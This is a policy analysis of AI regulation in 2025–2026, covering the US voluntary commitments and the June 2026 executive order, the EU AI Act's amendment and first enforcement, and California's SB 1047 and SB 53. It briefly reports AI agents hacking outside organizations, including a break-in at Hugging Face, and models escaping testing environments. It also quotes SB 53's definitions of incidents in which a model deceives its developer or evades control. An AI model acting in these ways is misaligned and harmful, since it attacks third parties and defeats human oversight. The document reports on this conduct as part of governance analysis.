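AI safety advocates argued among themselves in the spring of 2025 about how much damage the order had done. One thought that getting the Biden administration to adopt some of their ideas had been enough to create lasting Republican opposition on a subject that had been fairly neutral. Another, who had lobbied Congress, also thought the order was a mistake, because it would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly unless further laws followed, and going around legislators tended to make those laws harder to pass. A defender of the order said it had drawn attention to safety testing and made regulation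 of AI training a respectable idea. The defender also argued that a company that has to report bad results has a strong incentive to avoid getting them.

The advocates also disagreed about whether the opposition would last. The one who had lobbied Congress said that even in 2025 Republican staffers were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks, but were waiting to hear the new administration's position. Someone else pointed out that congressional Republicans were working that same week on protections for AI whistleblowers.

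The former lobbyist also argued that companies will oppose any serious AI bill whenever it is introduced, so advocates don't create that opposition by acting early. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024, most of whom would have had jobs even if nobody had proposed an AI safety law. This argument is compatible with the complaint about the order if the two are about different opponents. A company's opposition depends mostly on what a rule would cost it now or later, but a political party may oppose a rule because of who issued it. An executive order can therefore provoke partisan opposition that a bill with the same duties and sponsors from both parties would avoid.

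### Which promises became law

Two of the promises led to firmer measures, as we would expect if the inoculation view is right. SB 53 made the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework a legal duty in California. The White House promise to share information with governments led first to the testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and the federal government returned to the idea in 2026. The promise to work on society's greatest challenges was too vague to turn into a duty.

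But a promise can become law even if no one's opposition has softened. Wiener has said that people came to him because they didn't trust the promises, which suggests that SB 53 exists partly because the pledges were weak. Lawmakers also benefited from being able to copy the companies' own words. A company that has publicly said it will publish a framework can hardly argue that publishing one is impossible. This makes a narrow law easier to write, but it doesn't help with a law that goes beyond what companies have promised.

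The AI Now Institute argues that the companies' support for regulation was never worth much. In 2023 they said they firmly supported regulation, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that it was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047. Anthropic also opposed the bill at first, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. The institute thinks the companies adapted their principles to the political mood, and that the consensus on guardrails collapsed once power shifted toward people who wanted less regulation.

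AI Now calls SB 1047 a minor provision, which is debatable, since the bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the White House pledges, scored well above average at keeping them, and lobbied against SB 1047. This record fits poorly with the inoculation view, although a company could consistently want a federal law and oppose a state one. The companies evidently saw a large difference between doing something by choice and having to do it. Nobody knows whether they would have fought harder without the pledges, but the pledges did not make them accept the first serious bill that followed.

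### The "voluntary framework" of June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 brought AI oversight back to the attention of the White House, now held by the party that had promised to repeal Biden's order. In May, the administration drafted an order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that some industry officials wanted 14 days. Trump withdrew the draft on May 21, reportedly out of concern that it would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

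Trump signed a milder version on June 2. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government would choose those partners together. The order stated that this section did not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

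Commentators disagreed about how much the order mattered. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration still had little appetite for regulating the industry. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argued that an official test of dangerous capabilities was exactly what a mandatory system would need, and a stronger foundation than Biden's order had provided. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objected for the same reason, calling the order a mistake because it prepared the way for licensing. The order's written promise not to license anyone did not address this slippery slope argument. Just Security was less worried, arguing on June 8 that courts would quickly stop any attempt at mandatory permits that had no plausible basis in a statute.

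Four days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not think this kind of access process should become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad release in July.

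In an August article, Conner argued that these steps together amounted to a licensing system, although none of them created one alone. OpenAI was free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner also thought Biden's requirements had been small in comparison. Conner returned to the argument in Lawfare that October (Conner, 2026, in *The Many Open Questions*). The administration had still not published the framework, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had been allowed to read it.

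There is a strong but incomplete case for calling the framework licensing. As far as the public knows, it lacks a licensing law's published criteria, universal coverage and appeals process. It leaves out a large part of the industry. According to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, it covers only closed models, not those whose weights anyone can download. But a developer of closed models still has to assume that the government can stop a release, which is the main practical effect of a license.

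### Did the voluntary step lead to the firm one?

The voluntary framework probably did not prepare anyone for compulsion, given the order of events. Commerce imposed the export controls ten days after Trump signed the order, and the administration did not finish the framework until August. Companies had no time to get used to voluntary review and find it harmless. The pressure came from a power the government already had and from alarm about what Mythos could do. Without them, the framework might have remained as optional as the 2023 promises.

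The events of 2026 are good evidence that Republican opposition to examining models was not lasting, but they don't show that Biden's order did no harm. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to Biden, told Politico that the Trump administration had dismissed the risks and so had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts it needed. Khan called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models. He has an obvious interest in defending the earlier approach, but if the government lost a year and a half of preparation because Biden's order was repealed, then making the reporting duty a partisan target did real harm.

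Some companies responded to the secret framework by asking for clearer rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some in the industry were yearning for a return to Biden-style regulation. By August, Anthropic wanted mandatory testing and was willing to let the government block dangerous models, while OpenAI wanted Congress to set one national standard. These companies began to prefer a public rule with limits after finding that, without a law, an official might decide case by case. This was hedging as Meckling describes it, rather than a result of a mild first experience of oversight.

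The framework's secrecy also created opponents who did not object to safety testing. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking how it evaluated models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group Protect Democracy had sued for information. A coalition from both left and right wanted the White House to publish the document. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that had read it were mostly large, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A voluntary measure can therefore provoke opposition when its terms are secret, a problem that published promises and transparency laws don't have.

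In July the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the framework and the export controls "a licensing system in disguise". At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House, which calls for stronger internal controls and independent audits. Cato's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described it as in many ways a positive step. The administration and several of the companies were the same, but this time nobody was threatening to take a model off the market. Republicans had made a similar distinction when they repealed Biden's order but ignored the earlier voluntary promises. One think tank's view is limited evidence, but in both cases the critics objected to compulsion and not to voluntary promises.

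Voluntary commitments may hinder legislation even if nobody attacks them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the joint commitment as a stopgap. It had no means of enforcement, and Trump, who called it "morally binding", still opposed federal legislation. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that agreement in Congress was "elusive". Under those conditions, lawmakers can cite new promises to justify inaction, though they were already doing very little. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that the commitment was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Meta had accepted a similar stopgap in 2023, with promises meant to last until regulation replaced them, but it lobbied against SB 1047 a year later.

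## The EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models compared with high-risk rules

While American companies were making promises to the White House in 2023, the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, which would make some of what they promised compulsory. The Act puts heavy duties on many uses of AI and lighter ones on the companies that train general-purpose models, and opponents could attack either set of duties.

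The heavy duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses credit or helps the police. Others are safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the data used to develop it, keep technical records and show that it meets the requirements before putting it on the market.

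The rules for general-purpose models cover fewer companies. The Commission's guidelines, as reported in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, define such a model as one that can generate language and took more than 10²³ computing operations to train. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), developers must keep documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of human control and help with biological weapons, and report serious incidents.

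The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are a transparency law for ordinary models, but developers of the largest models must also reduce risks as well as describe them, and regulators can order changes. This makes the rules more demanding than SB 53 and a borderline case of a modest win.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine for model developers as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most breaches of the high-risk rules carry the same maximum, so the size of the fines can't explain why opponents treated the two sets of rules differently. The rules differ more in who has to comply. Only a few companies, most of them American, train the largest models, while the high-risk rules affect banks, employers and manufacturers all over Europe.

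### 2023: three governments against the model rules

Opponents attacked the rules for general-purpose models before they attacked the high-risk rules, and the dispute nearly kept the whole Act from passing. The Commission's 2021 proposal was about uses of AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to add duties for foundation models, the term then used for large models that other products build on.

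On November 9, 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed any duties for general-purpose models at a technical meeting of the Council, which represents national governments. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* reports that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said that when he left the room, he would have put the Act's chance of passing at "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

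Nine days later the three governments circulated a paper asking for a code of conduct instead of binding rules, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) added that they proposed no penalties at first. The governments were worried for two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Fortune (2023) reported that Mistral cofounder Cédric O was leading the company's lobbying. O had been France's minister for digital affairs until the year before.

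In November 2023, the three governments wanted stricter rules for companies that offered high-risk applications and voluntary ones for the underlying models, so the high-risk rules looked politically safer. But by 2026 the model rules were in force, and Germany's chancellor was pressing to loosen the high-risk rules for industry.

Negotiators reached a deal that December. The model duties stayed in and were binding, but developers could use a code of practice to show that they complied.

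### 2025: the code and the calls for a pause

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties began in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as using manipulative AI systems, applied from February 2025, as did a duty to make sure staff understood AI. The duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026.

Opposition grew again as the model duties approached. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned Europe against excessive regulation of AI. Bloomberg reported in April that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice. On July 3 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published an open letter asking the EU to "stop the clock" for two years on both the model duties and the high-risk ones. A Commission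 spokesperson rejected the request the next day.

The Commission published the finished code a week after the letter. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a recognized way to meet its legal duties, which apply whether or not it signs.

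Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the code. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the copyright rules. This is one company's choice, but it suggests that the company minded other duties more than those closest to AI safety. Leicht's warning about association would apply here, since a developer that objects to copyright rules may end up attacking a code that also contains safety rules.

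Mistral changed its behavior more than any other company. In 2023 it had helped turn the French government against binding model rules. In July 2025 it signed both the code and the letter asking for a pause. Mistral evidently still wanted the duties delayed, so it probably signed the code as a hedge of the kind Meckling describes, not because it had come to like regulation. Its actions show that a company can comply with a rule while still lobbying against it.

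### What the EU changed in 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which would amend the Act to postpone the high-risk duties but leave the duties for general-purpose models in place. "Omnibus" is the EU's term for a bill that changes several laws together.

Negotiations on the omnibus stalled in the spring of 2026 over AI in industrial products. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted looser rules for industrial AI because other laws already covered many of the products, and that Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on AI, replied that handing everything to sectoral laws would split the Act into twelve separate compliance systems. The negotiators compromised by moving only machinery to sectoral law.

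Negotiators announced a provisional deal on May 7. Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The table compares the original dates with those in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026).

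| Part of the Act | Original start | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028, with machinery moved to its own safety law |
| Staff understanding of AI | February 2025 | Still in force, but companies need not guarantee any particular level |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, December 2026 for those already on sale |
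| Banned practices | February 2025 | Still in force, with new bans from December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines and other powers over model developers | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The sixteen-month delay will permanently exempt some high-risk systems from the requirements. A company that puts a system on the market before the new date can keep selling it without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Selling a single unit before that date exempts all later copies of the same design. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

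Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count unless its failure would endanger someone. They gave the Commission power to limit the Act's requirements where another product law protects people equally well, and they gave medium-sized companies some of the concessions that small ones already had. But most of the high-risk requirements remained in the Act's text, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

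The amendment that gave manufacturers delays also made the Act stricter in other places. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that produce child sexual abuse material. Systems not designed for this are exempt if the provider has reasonable safeguards. The amendment also put the biggest AI developers under stronger oversight by giving the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. When overseeing these systems, the office can inspect a company's premises, make the company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

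### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over model developers began on schedule on August 2, 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to fix a problem or take the model off the market, and fine the company (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The office first used these powers on August 24. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in an interview, reported in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stopped people or AI from stealing the models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. It had also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests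 as a step before any formal investigation.

In July, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. It was unclear whether the Act covered models that escaped from a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers contested the law's reach. In late November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

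These steps are recent. For the year before them, the model duties were law, but companies faced no prospect of a fine. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes the supervision in that period as very cooperative. Some companies seem to have taken advantage of this approach. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that developers' disclosures about their training data remained vague, and Euractiv found that some had published nothing.

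A company has little reason to campaign against a duty that it can neglect without penalty. The calm around the model rules between August 2025 and August 2026 is therefore weak evidence that companies had accepted them. Their response to the first large fine would be a better test. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants the rules enforced, told Soares that only about 35 people at the office worked on enforcement, and argued that they should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That would be sensible with so few staff, but the whole burden of enforcement would then fall on the companies best able to oppose it.

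### Why the high-risk rules gave way

Parliament and the Council said they delayed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their point of contact would be, according to a briefing by Parliament's researchers, although the deadline had passed the previous August. Developers of general-purpose models didn't have this problem, because their code of practice was ready before their duties began and a single regulator in Brussels was responsible for them.

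Missing standards can explain why lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties and not the model duties, but they don't explain the permanent changes. The duty to make sure staff understood AI wasn't waiting for a standard, since it had already applied for more than a year when lawmakers softened it. A shortage of standards also wouldn't be a reason to move machinery into another law permanently.

Concern about competitiveness explains those changes better. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published a report for the Commission on why Europe's economy was falling behind. The report listed heavy regulation of technology among the causes, which gave companies an authoritative source to cite. In a speech a year later, Draghi said that the Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications and that the code had clarified what developers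 had to do. He wanted the EU to pause the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks, and the EU did much the same in 2026.

Officials also linked the amendment to economic goals. Slovenia's communications regulator wrote that the wider package would make the EU more competitive in technology (AKOS, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the minister who spoke for the Council on its adoption mentioned innovation and growth (CADE, *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*). European manufacturers gained the most, and a chancellor had spoken on their behalf.

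American pressure is the weakest of the explanations for what the EU cut. The EU kept the duties for general-purpose models, began enforcing them on time and gave the AI Office more power over the developers' products. Those duties fell mostly on American companies, and the US mission had objected to them, so they are the rules the EU would most likely have weakened to satisfy the US government.

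Washington could still affect enforcement, because the Commission can give way quietly by not opening a case. In July 2026, after Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The Commission knows that fining OpenAI or Anthropic could bring the same response. But it has questioned both companies, and so far it doesn't seem to have been frightened off.

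The Commission left the duties for general-purpose models alone in its November 2025 proposal. Anthropic announced Mythos five months later, in 2026, the same year OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. These alarming events therefore can't be the main reason the duties survived, but they may have made it harder for anyone to add cuts later.

### What the Act says for each view

The Act gives the lightning-rod view some support. Its opponents did not attack only the expensive parts. Three large governments attacked the model rules in 2023, the US mission attacked the code in 2025, and the companies that asked for a pause wanted it to cover both the model rules and the high-risk rules. Lawmakers then reopened the whole law before most of the high-risk rules had begun to apply, which put the model rules at risk too, regardless of what the Commission had proposed. An advocate who cares mainly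 about catastrophic risk could reasonably conclude that it was dangerous to put the safety duties in the same law as rules for hiring software and factory machines.

The outcome supports the inoculation view. The narrow rules took effect on time, most of the leading developers signed the code, and a major revision left the substance of the rules intact. The high-risk rules, which imposed costs on many companies, gave way, as one would expect from Patashnik's emphasis on imposed losses. Colorado's broad law and California's narrow one offer a similar contrast.

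The evidence favors a version of the inoculation view in which low cost and a small number of affected companies protect a rule. It gives much less support to the idea that companies grow used to oversight. The model rules cost less overall than the high-risk rules, but they also had a finished code, a central regulator and mostly foreign targets. They had been in force for almost a year when the amendment passed, while the main high-risk duties had not started. Any of these differences could have protected the model rules, and it is unclear from the Act which mattered most.

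The timing does resemble that of the earlier disclosure laws, since Vermont's food label and the oil payments rule were overturned before they had been in force for long. Opponents of the AI Act also concentrated on whatever was about to take effect, targeting the code in the months before August 2025 and the high-risk rules in the months before August 2026. The duty to ensure that staff understand AI is an exception, because it was softened when it was already in force. But it applied to nearly every company that sold or professionally used AI, so it had many more potential opponents than the model rules.

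Whether a rule survives is also an imperfect measure of how much opposition it provoked. Lawmakers may keep a rule despite strong opposition from companies, or drop one because the standards aren't ready, even if hardly anyone opposes it.

There is little sign that the Act made people who wanted strong rules complacent. Before the Commission's new powers began, researchers and campaign groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". After the Hugging Face incident, Benifei criticized the EU for learning about it from a company's blog post and called on the AI Office to be more active. In November several safety groups, joined by two members of Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders for full enforcement. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties still relied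 on companies' own declarations. The existing rules gave these campaigners a specific weakness to criticize, though the hacking incidents would probably have led to demands for stronger oversight anyway.

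## SB 53 and the state laws before and after it

California's legislature passed two bills that covered only the largest AI models, whereas the EU put its duties for those models into a law that also covers hiring software and lifts. The first California bill, in 2024, was strict, and the second, in 2025, was modest. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. The two bills are about the closest American AI policy comes to a comparison between a strict rule and a modest one, although the political climate may have changed in the year between them.

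### SB 1047 and the veto

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut a model down completely before they started training it. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation ($10 million for a company that had spent $100 million on computing) and 30% for later ones. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen developers, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

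The big developers and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against the bill, and so did some of Newsom's fellow Democrats. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom in August 2024 and called the dangers "hypothetical". Two opponents in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said in 2026 that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna wanted a federal institute to regulate AI instead, so at least some of the opposition was to a state law rather than to regulation in general.

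Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He also warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

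That is the complacency argument, which Newsom used against a strict bill. It applies at least as well to SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and requires less of their developers. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, so concern about a false sense of security probably did not decide the veto.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers and policy experts to recommend an approach. Their report came out in June 2025, and Wiener revised SB 53 to follow it. This made the bill harder for the governor to reject, regardless of the companies' views.

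### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), stresses that the bill sets no standard for what the framework should contain. But the company must comply with whatever it publishes, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The extent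 of a company's legal duties under the framework therefore depends largely on how much it chose to promise.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries stay confidential, and companies can black out trade secrets in what they publish.

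The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Developers have 15 days to tell the emergency office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. The following count:

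- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to bring out that behavior.

The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents from retaliation when they report dangers to the authorities, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

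### What Wiener gave up

SB 53 passed without SB 1047's shutdown requirement, and Wiener also cut back earlier drafts of SB 53. The committee listed those cuts in its analysis and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | Earlier draft of SB 53 | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Outside audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
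| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Certain critical safety incidents | Reportable even without harm | Reportable only if they cause harm |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney general could do it by regulation | Only the legislature can, with advice from a state department |
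| City and county rules on frontier models | Not restricted | Overridden |

Some of these cuts were larger than they look. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* points out that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The override of local rules was a small version of the clause that won over the cigarette companies in 1965, but a state can offer companies only a little of the preemption they want, since it has no power over other states or Congress.

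The final votes on SB 53 were 57 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. These margins were comfortable, but the Senate had first passed the bill 37 to 0. That version dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and Wiener added the publishing duties afterwards. Even these light publishing duties attracted some opposition that the earlier version had avoided.

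### What the companies did

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the final votes and gave technical help with the drafting. It would have preferred a federal law, but CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* quotes it as saying AI advances "won’t wait for consensus in Washington".

*Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) reported shortly after the signing that OpenAI, Meta and Google had lobbied against SB 53. Critics complained of duplicate reporting and harm to innovation. All three companies had also lobbied against SB 1047, so removing the audits, the shutdown requirement and most of the fines did not win the support of any of them before SB 53 passed. The stake formula predicts this for companies that care mainly about what a first law might lead to.

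OpenAI warned of a "CEQA for AI innovation", referring to California's environmental review law, which started small and grew large. In 1972 the state's supreme court extended CEQA to private building projects that needed government approval, and neighbors, unions and rival businesses could then sue to hold up construction. SB 53 mostly prevents that kind of growth, because only the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer for failing to publish or report. The legislature could still expand SB 53 by amending it, and OpenAI had reason to worry about that, but the legislature could also have passed a stricter law without having SB 53 to build on.

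Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. Three others, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless Wiener amended it, and he held talks with TechNet. The committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last cuts, so the official list may overstate how many still objected.

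Some people who had fought SB 1047 softened. Tran names Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, among those who praised SB 53 as more balanced and technically realistic. But Andreessen Horowitz had helped launch Leading the Future a month before the signing, and a super PAC built to last for several elections does not close because one bill turned out better than expected. Casado's view is decent evidence that a narrow bill gives critics less to attack on the merits, but weak evidence that they will spend less on politics.

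### New York, Illinois and the turn to narrower bills

New York's RAISE Act was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature when Newsom signed SB 53, and it was stricter in several ways. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, the bill would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident and faced fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would have applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, whatever their revenue.

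Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it to look more like SB 53. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and dropped the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, but kept the 72-hour deadline. Illinois later adopted its own frontier AI law, SB 315.

Observers usually count the spread of these laws as a success for SB 53, since companies now face similar duties in several states and cannot dismiss California as an exception. The change in New York also shows a drawback. Once California had a mild law that its governor was promoting as a blueprint, opponents of RAISE could ask Hochul to make the bill consistent with it, a much easier request for a governor to grant than a veto. In this case, the modest law weakened a stronger one without making voters complacent. But without SB 53 as a model, Hochul might have vetoed RAISE,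 as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

Lawmakers elsewhere had begun to favor narrow bills before either governor signed. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, followed 1,102 AI bills in the 2025 sessions. Only twelve, in nine states, dealt with catastrophic risk from AI. Another 33 were broad consumer protection bills like the one Colorado passed in 2024, and these made little progress. Two of the twelve safety bills, SB 53 and RAISE, succeeded. That is a better record than the broad bills had, but both came from large Democratic states where the sponsors had worked hard on them, so the success rate may not hold elsewhere.

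Tran describes the same shift towards specific problems, citing AI in mental health care, which Nevada, Illinois and Utah restricted in 2025. By 2026 narrow bills were the norm. Lawmakers could have learned to write them from SB 53, but they could as easily have learned it from SB 1047's veto or from Colorado's troubles, which were harder to ignore.

### Colorado's broad law

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or an apartment. It required developers and business users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, which would have given many employers, banks, landlords and hospitals new duties. So many of them objected that the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026.

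In December 2025 President Trump's order against state AI laws singled out the Colorado act. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, to stop Colorado from enforcing the act, arguing that the act violated the Constitution. Colorado repealed it the same year. SB 53, which passed a year after the Colorado act, covered few companies and stayed in force.

The two laws differ in subject as well as breadth, so we can't conclude that breadth sank Colorado's. Preventing discrimination by algorithms is a cause associated with the left, and the president objected to Colorado's law on that ground in his order, saying it might force AI models to give false answers. An equally broad law about cyberattacks might have annoyed just as many businesses without giving the White House an ideological reason to attack it.

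Comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 helps to separate the two explanations. SB 1047 was also about catastrophes and covered only the largest models, yet it met fierce opposition and the governor vetoed it. So a safe subject and a small number of targets do not protect a bill that demands a lot. The comparison doesn't show how much the subject matters when the demands are light.

AB 2013 fills part of that gap. This narrow California disclosure law, which took effect on the same day as SB 53, requires companies to publish information about the data they used to train generative AI. It does not address discrimination. xAI sued to block it on December 29, 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

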